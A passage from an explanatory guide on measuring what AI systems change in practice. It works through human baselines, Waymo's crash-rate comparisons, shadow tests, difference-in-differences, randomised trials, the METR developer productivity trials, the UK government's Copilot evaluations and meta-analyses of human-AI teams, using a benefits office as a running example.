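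How much information and time officers should get depends on what the office wants to find out. To decide which method to use, it should let officers read the whole file and take as long as they normally do, since that is what the model would replace. To find out whether officers or the model draw better conclusions from the same facts, it would have to limit both to those facts. Dressel and Farid's participants saw much less than a judge does, so the study provides little evidence about replacing judges. The office should also give each kind of mistake the same weight when it instructs officers as when it trains the model. If it tells officers to avoid bothering claimants but trains the model only to find overpayments, a count of overpayments found will favour the model.

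The choice of people matters as much as the choice of cases. Suppose officers' success rates vary with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and the office tests five officers. Their average could easily be 3 points too high or too low (7/√5) because of who took part, and giving each officer more claims wouldn't reduce that error. If the five are volunteers, they may also be keener than their colleagues. The office should draw officers at random from those who do the work, and report how much their success rates differed.

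*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, which measure how well people do on a test given to an AI model. It concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

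Even a good human baseline describes only particular people working under particular conditions. Evaluators need a separate test to find out whether people using the system do better than people alone and the system alone.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to *Safety Impact*, a data page on the company's website, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares these cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

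| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. These differences are far too large to be chance, but their size depends on several decisions about what to count.

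**Exposure.** The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. Its cars drove about 5 million driverless miles there in 2024 and about 62 million in the next 18 months. That is roughly 14 crashes per million miles in 2024 and no more than 6.5 since. The newspaper also reports that Waymo's rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to under 6 in 2026, but does not say which places these rates cover. Some of this improvement may come from a rule change in June 2025, after which companies no longer had to report many of the most minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator.

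Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are comparable only if they count the same kinds of crash. Companies had to report almost any contact involving their driverless cars, while human drivers often tell nobody about a dented bumper. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. In their sample, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, but only 64 seemed serious enough to report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) below the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. Comparing all 372 incidents with the human rate would have made Waymo look much worse than human drivers.

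These judgements are subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each. The researchers may have judged Waymo too harshly, since the records mentioned police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they rated clearly reportable, across all companies. Their results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

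A crash rate can count either crashes or the vehicles in them. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo's figures count its own cars, so the human figure has to count vehicles as well. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower number would understate the human crash rate by over 40%. The Los Angeles Times made a similar mistake when it wrote that Waymo had avoided injuries to 841 people, since Waymo's figure of 841 counts crashes.

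**Roads and places.** Both comparisons leave out motorways, where Waymo has driven too little to measure. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) also matches vehicle and road types. None of Waymo's current cities has much snow, so the results don't extend to winter in a city like Minneapolis. Within a city, Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts are more dangerous.

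The adjustments can make a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate it at 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which multiplies the police figure by about 1.47. That correction accounts for nearly the whole gap between the two sources in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. The rest of the San Francisco gap probably comes from Waymo's weighting by district and from the much wider area around the city that Teoh and colleagues included. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than the company's human estimate and 47% lower than Teoh and colleagues' estimate. The evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

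A car without a driver or passenger has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes above a certain severity from all companies that report driverless operation. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When there were people in the driverless car, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This is a rough estimate, because occupied trips may also differ in route and time of day. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes in which they deploy are down by the same 82%. That is a good answer for crashes as a whole, but empty cars still make the injury figures look better than the driving alone would.

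Waymo counts its own miles and writes its own crash reports. The IIHS researchers used the same data, so their study checks Waymo's method more than the data itself. NHTSA can investigate a company that reports inconsistently, and Waymo publishes its data for others to re-analyse. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the operator usually has the best information and also an interest in the result. They see this as a reason for openness and independent replication, not for rejecting the company's analysis.

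**Rare outcomes.** Human drivers in the IIHS data had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have about six over the distance Waymo has driven. That is too few for a firm comparison, and Waymo does not publish one. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

### Ranking one company against another

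Crash counts alone cannot show which driverless car is safest, because they don't account for how far each car drove. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had 18 crashes in California this year, far fewer than Waymo, but it has not published its cars' mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily. NHTSA collects crash reports to find defects and enforce recalls, which does not require mileage. Lin and colleagues recommend that before comparing systems, evaluators state which capability they want to measure, which outcome represents it, how much opportunity each system had to fail, where it operated, how the data were produced, and what it is being compared with. The benefits office would need the same information to compare two of its branches, since the branch that finds more overpayments may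 simply receive more claims.

Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, which avoids the need for mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. But a language model classified the crashes from the companies' own descriptions, and its classifications matched the structured records only 74% of the time. A check without the language model did not confirm the result under every set of assumptions. A lower share also doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate, because it could result from a higher rate of other crashes.

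Differences in how companies keep records complicate even this approach. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, which has since closed its service, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also an unreliable sign of severity. Among all 2,450 crashes in the study, including some with a human supervising the car, tow trucks took away only the self-driving car in 791 and the other vehicle in 159. Jang attributes this to companies collecting cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even when the damage is slight.

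### Which drivers, and which journeys?

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of everyone who drives in its cities, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That suits a city deciding whether more driverless taxis would make its streets safer. A sober person deciding whether to drive home would want a comparison with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Waymo has used an attentive, unimpaired driver as a standard in simulations, but not in its crash-rate comparisons.

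Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than drivers in general. Newer cars have better safety equipment, which could explain some of this difference. Comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models partly controls for this, and the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%.

Someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber needs to know how often Uber drivers crash. Waymo says that no public data cover such drivers across a wide range of outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a narrower comparison of Uber, Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco by Chen and Shladover (2024).

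The effect on a whole city also depends on what passengers would otherwise have done. Waymo argues that its service would increase the number of crashes only if driving overall grew by more than 80%. The figure applies more accurately to the share of Waymo's own miles that are extra driving. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, so they reduce the total as long as at least 18% of their miles replace miles that a person would have driven. This assumes the remaining trips would otherwise have caused no crashes, for instance because people would have stayed at home. Most taxi trips probably replace another car journey, but Waymo's crash data do not record what its passengers would have done instead.

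## How can the difference the system makes be measured?

A before-and-after comparison attributes to the system the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Suppose the benefits office finds 300 overpayments in December, switches to its model in January and finds 350 that month. The model may have caused the increase, but so may something else. The present method finds 60% of all overpayments, so it would also have found 350 in January if a change in the rules had raised the total from 500 to about 583. The office might also have trained its officers that month, or begun to record small errors that it used to ignore.

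Organisations also tend to look for a new system after a bad spell. The office finds about 300 overpayments in an average month, with a standard deviation of about 14.5 from chance alone, so in the worst of twelve ordinary months it would find about 276 on average. If the office bought a model because of that month, and the model was no better than the present method, the count would probably return to about 300 anyway, through regression to the mean, and the model would seem to have found 24 more.

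The office wants to compare January with the counterfactual, the same claims in the same month without the model. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every method uses a substitute and assumes it is close enough. The table lists four methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What the office does | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The model ranks the claims, but officers choose as before | Acting on the list would not change how people behave |
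| Staggered introduction | Branches start using the model in different months | Without the model, all the branches would have changed by the same amount |
| Estimation from past decisions | Analysts compare strict and lenient decision-makers | Each decision-maker received similar cases |
| Randomised trial | A lottery decides which claims the model handles | The method used on one group does not affect the other |

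The order is only a guide. A staggered introduction across fifty branches could easily be more convincing than a study of patchy old records.

### Running the model without using it

In shadow mode, the model produces its list every month and nobody acts on it. The office can see whether the list arrives on time and covers every type of claim, with no risk to claimants. The office can learn much less about how many overpayments the model would find.

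Suppose that 400 claims are on both the model's list and the officers' list. Officers check these and find 200 overpayments. They find another 100 among the 600 claims that only they chose. Nobody checks the 600 claims that only the model chose, so the office doesn't know that these contain 150 overpayments. If the office assumed that the 50% success rate on the shared claims applied to the model's whole list, it would expect 500 overpayments, when the list actually contains 350. The shared claims are a poor guide to the rest of the model's list because officers also found them suspicious.

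The office could check a random 100 of the 600 unchecked claims. It would find about 25 overpayments, so the 600 probably contain between 100 and 200, and the model's whole list between 300 and 400. That range is too wide to show whether the model's list contains more overpayments than the officers' 300. Checking all 600 would answer the question for that month, at a cost of €60,000.

Even then, shadow mode could not show how people would respond to the list. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the defendant is later arrested for a violent crime. A shadow test would have missed this effect because the judges would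 not have seen the recommendations.

### Starting in one branch before another

Suppose the office has two branches, North and South, which each make 500 checks a month. North starts using the model in January, and South starts in July.

| Overpayments found | December | January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, with the model from January | 150 | 185 | +35 |
| South, still waiting | 150 | 160 | +10 |

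South's result suggests that, even without the model, North would have found about 10 more overpayments than before. The estimated effect of the model is therefore 25 extra overpayments found per 500 checks, or 50 per 1,000. This method is called difference-in-differences. Looking at North alone would have given an estimate of 70 per 1,000.

One month of results is not enough, because the four counts in the table all vary by chance and the estimate of 25 has a standard error of about 21. With six months of results before the change and six after, the standard error would fall to about 8.5.

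More data would not help if the two branches' results would have diverged anyway. North's manager may have volunteered because North had just hired better officers. The office can check whether the branches' results moved together in earlier months, but not how North would have performed in January without the system. Randomly choosing the order in which branches start using the system is a better safeguard, at least when there are many branches.

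When branches start using the model at different times, the office should compare each new starter only with branches that have not started yet. Officers in a branch that already uses the model may still be getting better at using it. If the office treated their improvement as the background trend, it would subtract part of the model's effect from the result.

### Learning from decisions already made

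Even with years of records, an organisation will find it difficult to evaluate a model from those records alone, because they contain outcomes only for the cases on which someone chose to act, a problem known as selective labels. Even the benefits office's test result of 350 could be obtained only if officers checked every claim at the top of the model's ranking, including those they would normally have left alone.

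The best-known attempt to deal with this problem is Kleinberg and colleagues' (2018) study of New York City judges, who decided whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. Court records show whether released defendants returned to court, but nobody can know whether jailed defendants would have. So if an algorithm recommends releasing many of the people whom judges jailed, the records can't show whether that would have been a mistake.

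Judges see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so the defendants they jail may be riskier than released defendants of the same age with the same charge and criminal record. It may therefore be wrong to assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones.

The researchers instead used differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The following invented figures show how a method called contraction uses this.

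| Per 1,000 defendants | Released | Failed to return to court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 140 |
| Lenient judge's releases, without the 100 that the algorithm rates riskiest | 800 | 120 |

The analyst starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released and has the algorithm jail the riskiest until 800 are left, as many as the strict judge released. Of the 100 people removed, 60 had failed to return. The algorithm therefore does better than the strict judge, with 120 failures to return instead of 140. The analyst knows all the outcomes needed for this comparison because the lenient judge released all 900 people.

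In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm's predictions could reduce crime (which here includes failing to return to court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Contraction can only test the effect of jailing people whom some judge released. Evaluating a rule that would free defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed requires an assumption about how those defendants would behave. The comparison can also mislead if lenient judges are unusually good at noticing things that the records leave out, since the people they release would then be safer than their records suggest.

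Judges may also care about outcomes that the algorithm does not predict. A judge who worries most about violent crime might knowingly release someone who is likely to miss a court date but unlikely to hurt anyone. That release would count as an error if measured only by missed court dates. Finally, a simulation may assume that judges always follow the algorithm, but in real courts they can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so the gain in practice depends partly on how often they override it.

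The benefits office could use contraction if each officer received a random pile of claims and decided how many to check. If it sends difficult claims to specialists, the officers' piles are not comparable. A simpler solution is to use 100 of the 1,000 monthly checks on claims drawn at random. These would find about 5 overpayments instead of 30, so the office would give up about €10,000 a month. After a year it would have about 60 overpayments from random checks and could count how many were on the model's list. If the model's recall is 70%, about 42 would be on the list, and the recall estimate would have a margin of error of 12 percentage points. The office would also have its first fair estimate of the total number of overpayments.

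### A randomised trial for the benefits office

In a randomised trial, the office would split each month's claims in half at random. It would use the model to fill 500 places from one half and the present method to fill 500 from the other. The two halves would differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody has recorded, so the analyst wouldn't have to know why officers choose the claims they do.

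The office should calculate beforehand how many checks it needs. It wants to detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to 35%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The number of checks in each group is

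*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.30 and *p*₂ = 0.35, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4375/0.0025, or about 1,370 checks per group. The two groups together need about 2,740 checks, nearly three months of the office's whole capacity. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a gain half as large would take almost four times as many checks, or nearly eleven months.

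*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts advice from fields such as medicine and economics into 33 guidelines, recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on the risk of a false alarm for new claims about the effects of AI, because early errors in a young field can set bad precedents. That would raise the office's requirement to about 2,330 checks per group, or nearly five months. The guidelines allow a looser standard for trials with more than 1,000 participants per group if the researchers registered their plans in advance. They are written for trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, while the office would be allocating claims. An office choosing between two ways of filling its own list can reasonably keep to 5%. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

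Suppose the trial goes as the office hopes, with success rates of exactly 30% and 35%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so the office could be fairly sure that the model finds more overpayments. But the model has to raise the success rate by about 3.8 points to cover its full cost of €15,000 a month, and a true gain below that would still be quite possible. Showing that a system is worth its cost may therefore take a larger trial than showing that it has an effect.

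If the model is better, the trial also costs roughly €27,400, because the 1,370 checks made by the present method will find about 69 fewer overpayments than the model would have. But an office that skipped the trial and adopted a useless model would waste €180,000 a year.

Officers may not always do what the lottery requires. If they follow the model's list for only 80% of its places and choose the other claims as before, the gain will shrink from 5 points to 4. The office should still compare the two groups as the lottery created them (an intention-to-treat analysis), because this measures the 4 points it gains by giving officers the list. If it dropped the claims on which officers ignored the model, the groups might no longer be comparable, since officers may have skipped the claims that looked hopeless.

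### Developers who felt faster

Trials are especially useful when people have a strong impression of how well a tool works. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) of METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

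The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The slowdown may not generalise well to other programmers, because these developers knew their projects very well, which left less for an AI tool to add. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The gap between perceived and measured speed matters more widely, because many organisations have only their employees' impressions to go on. A survey of these 16 developers would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

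METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
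| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later estimates suggest that AI had begun to speed developers up, although both intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

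A trial understates the benefit of AI when developers hold back tasks on which it helps. Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on a third of tasks and none on the rest, and that every task takes equally long without it. The average saving is about 13%. If developers hold back half the tasks on which AI helps, the remaining half makes up only a fifth of the trial, and the measured saving falls to 8%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis posted on a forum, explores how large the distortion could be. It arrives at a speed-up of 20%, compared with about 6% in the data overall, but its author deliberately chose values that favour a large effect and does not present 20% as a best guess.

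Other problems affected the measurements. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some found it hard to report how much time they spent on a task, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data provide only very weak evidence of how much faster.

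It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and giving everyone fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part. The trial would also be less able to detect an effect. An employer can avoid some of these problems. The benefits office's lottery would cover every claim that arrives, and officers could not keep any out.

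### Asking civil servants how much time they saved

The British government collected employees' own estimates of how much time they saved with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. According to the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 employees received licences. *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) reports that they said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But this figure depends on their guesses about how long they would have spent without Copilot, and the METR trial shows how wrong such guesses can be.

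The Department for Business and Trade piloted M365 Copilot with 1,000 licences (Thomas and Woolgar, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, 2025). Its evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), is unusually clear about its limits and describes part of its method as "evidence-without-a-counterfactual". Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

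The department then adjusted the answers, counting the time spent as a loss if someone didn't use what Copilot produced or did a task only because Copilot was available. The average saving on brainstorming fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images became a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents barely changed, from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

Across all the recorded tasks, the adjusted savings average about 26 minutes per use. Respondents recorded slightly under one use per working day, so the saving is about 25 minutes a day. This is very close to the figure for the whole government but does little to confirm that figure, because both are based on people's guesses about the time saved.

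The diaries also came mostly from people who had wanted Copilot. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Only 32% of licence holders supplied a usable diary. Volunteers wrote 82% of those, so roughly 35% of volunteers responded, compared with 18% of the others. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but it could compare only those who had replied.

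To check the diaries, evaluators watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Another analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
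| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few for firm conclusions, and some may have been more skilled than others. Still, the data analysis results conflict with the diaries, in which people reported saving 0.6 hours per task. The results also show why time is a poor measure unless quality is measured too, since the people who made slides faster made much less accurate ones.

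The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, although it collected little data on this. Some staff used the time for more important work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may be good for the employee, but multiplying the 26 minutes saved by the number of civil servants would count it as extra output.

The Magenta Book, the Treasury's general guidance on evaluation, distinguishes between how a scheme worked in practice, what difference it made, and whether it was worth the cost. The department's diaries are good evidence of how staff used Copilot but weak evidence of the difference it made. The department left value for money to a separate assessment.

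The department could have had a counterfactual at little extra cost. It chose about 300 licence holders at random from its staff to make the pilot more representative. If it had also randomly chosen 300 staff to receive no licence, and measured both groups' work in the same way, it would have had a small randomised trial. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) came closer to a counterfactual, with a survey of 1,716 users, a second survey for comparison and an econometric analysis. Such an analysis can estimate Copilot's effect only if it accounts for every relevant difference between people with and without a licence.

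### Spillovers, practice and updates

A lottery makes two groups alike at the start, but they can affect each other later. An officer who works from the model's list on Monday may learn that a recent change of income is a warning sign, and choose better on Tuesday without the model. If this raised the success rate without the model from 30% to 32%, and the rate with the model was 35%, the trial would show a gain of 3 percentage points instead of the true 5. Staff without the system may also work harder to prove that they don't need it, or become discouraged and do less.

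The guidelines for AI trials recommend randomising whole teams when their members influence each other. This reduces spillovers but makes the result much less precise. If officers' success rates vary as much as assumed earlier, and a lottery gives the model to ten of the 20 officers, the difference between the two groups will have a standard error of about 3 points, however long the trial runs. The office could reduce this error by comparing each officer with their own earlier record. If it allocated claims instead of officers, two separate sets of officers could make the selections, so that nobody worked with both lists.

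People also need time to get used to a new system. Officers may distrust the model at first and use it better by the third month, or follow it eagerly until the novelty wears off. An average over the whole trial hides either pattern. With 500 checks per group, each month's estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the office can't expect to see a trend within three months. To detect one, it would have to keep a small comparison running for longer.

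AI tools can change faster than researchers can test them. The METR trial that found a slowdown covered tools from the first half of 2025, and within a year METR believed that its result no longer applied to the tools developers were using. A supplier can also update a model in the middle of a trial without telling anyone, in which case the trial measures an average across versions rather than the effect of either one. If the first version raised the success rate by 7 points and its replacement by 3, a trial divided equally between them would show a gain of 5 points.

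The guidelines recommend keeping the same version throughout the study and recording exactly which one people used. The office could make this a condition of its contract. If the supplier refused, the trial would measure the supplier's service over those months, including its updates. The office would still learn something about what it was buying, but it could not assume the next version would do as well.

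## Do people with the system do better than people or the system alone?

The benefits office has so far compared its model with its officers as if one would replace the other, much as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers. In practice, officers would probably look at the model's list and change it. Suppose they choose 1,000 claims this way and find 330 overpayments, which is more than the 300 they find alone but fewer than the 350 on the model's own list.

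Researchers say a combination of people and a system achieves "augmentation" if it does better than people alone, and "synergy" if it does better than both people alone and the system alone. The office has augmentation without synergy. But at 330 overpayments, it falls short of the 338 needed to cover the model's cost, and would be €3,000 a month worse off than if it had not bought the model.

Officers using the model's list could easily end up finding 330 overpayments. In the earlier shadow test, the 600 claims only on the model's list contained 150 overpayments, and the 600 only on the officers' list contained 100. If officers replace 240 of the model's claims with 240 of their own, and choose no better than at random within each set, they lose 60 overpayments and gain 40. But the two lists together contain 450 overpayments, so synergy is possible. Officers who removed 240 claims containing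 only 30 overpayments, and added 240 containing 60, would find 380.

An ordinary trial to test for synergy would be slow, because distinguishing a success rate of 33% from one of 35% would take about 8,800 checks in each group, or nearly 18 months of the office's whole capacity. It would be better to test only the swaps, because claims that stay on the list can't contribute to a difference in success rates. If staff check both the claims that officers removed and those they added, about 370 of each would be enough to detect a difference between 25% and 17%. At 240 swaps a month, that would take less than two months.

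### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. It expresses each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

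On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). If officers' success rates vary with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, as assumed earlier, officers with AI would find about 45 more overpayments per 1,000 checks than officers alone, and about 16 fewer than the better of officers alone or AI alone. The second comparison is slightly unfair to people with AI, because the better performer is chosen after seeing the results and may have done better partly by luck.

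In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people working with the system did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the results differ because creative work includes routine parts that a person can hand over to the system, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the system each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice.

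The result also depended on whether people or the system did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the system did better, the combination did worse than the system (*g* = −0.54). One research team used the same design for several tasks. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the combination 90%. When it was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73% and the combination 69%.

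A good system is hard to improve on because most of the answers a person could reject are right. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the system gets 73 right and 27 wrong. A person who rejects 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones corrects about 11 mistakes but introduces about 15, which lowers accuracy to 69%. To improve on the system's accuracy, the person must reject wrong answers more than 2.7 times as often as right ones (73/27). If the system were right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to be above 19. This assumes there are only two possible answers and all mistakes are equally bad.

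These experiments are now dated, because few of them involved generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated review of newer studies, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers on generative AI, which barely overlap with the earlier set.

| Average effect (*g*), with 95% confidence interval | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
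|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The pattern also holds with the newer technology, but the evidence for the second row is limited. Only 171 of the 1,955 new comparisons measured the AI alone, so more than 90% cannot be used to tell whether the person added anything. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In both reviews, results vary widely between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict what would happen in a particular office.

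The two reviews differ on explanations. In the older experiments, having the system explain its advice made no significant difference, while in the newer ones explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was also associated with better results in the newer studies. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

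Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors therefore achieved neither augmentation nor synergy. Written cases favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more accurate one would not necessarily help doctors more, since they gained so little from a model that already outscored unaided doctors by 18 points.

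In a trial with 685 patients, doctors using software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without the software. One plausible reason for the improvement is that doctors can immediately look at a marked spot and judge whether the software is right, while they can't check a suggested diagnosis as quickly.

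### Comparing judges, a score and both together

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can reveal whether a risk score reduces judges' mistakes, even though court records suffer from selective labels. In the trial, judges see the score in some cases, chosen at random, and not in the rest. The following figures are invented.

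| Per 1,000 cases | Judges without the score | Judges with the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, returned to court | 600 | 590 | −10 |
| Released, failed to return | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Not simply released | 250 | 280 | +30 |

Judges with the score wrongly release 20 fewer people. The records do not show how many of the 250 or the 280 would have returned to court. But because a lottery divided the cases, both groups should contain the same number of people who would return if released. If judges with the score release 10 fewer of these people, they must needlessly restrict 10 more. Total mistakes therefore fall by 10 per 1,000, even though nobody knows the total for either group.

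The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if a judge told a defendant about the score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. It also classifies a decision as right or wrong based only on what the person would do if released, without accounting for whether bail would have prevented the offence.

Ben-Michael and colleagues studied 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to release people on a signature alone or to demand a cash deposit. In randomly chosen cases, the judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that comes with a recommendation. Showing judges the assessment did not significantly change their rate of mistakes, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

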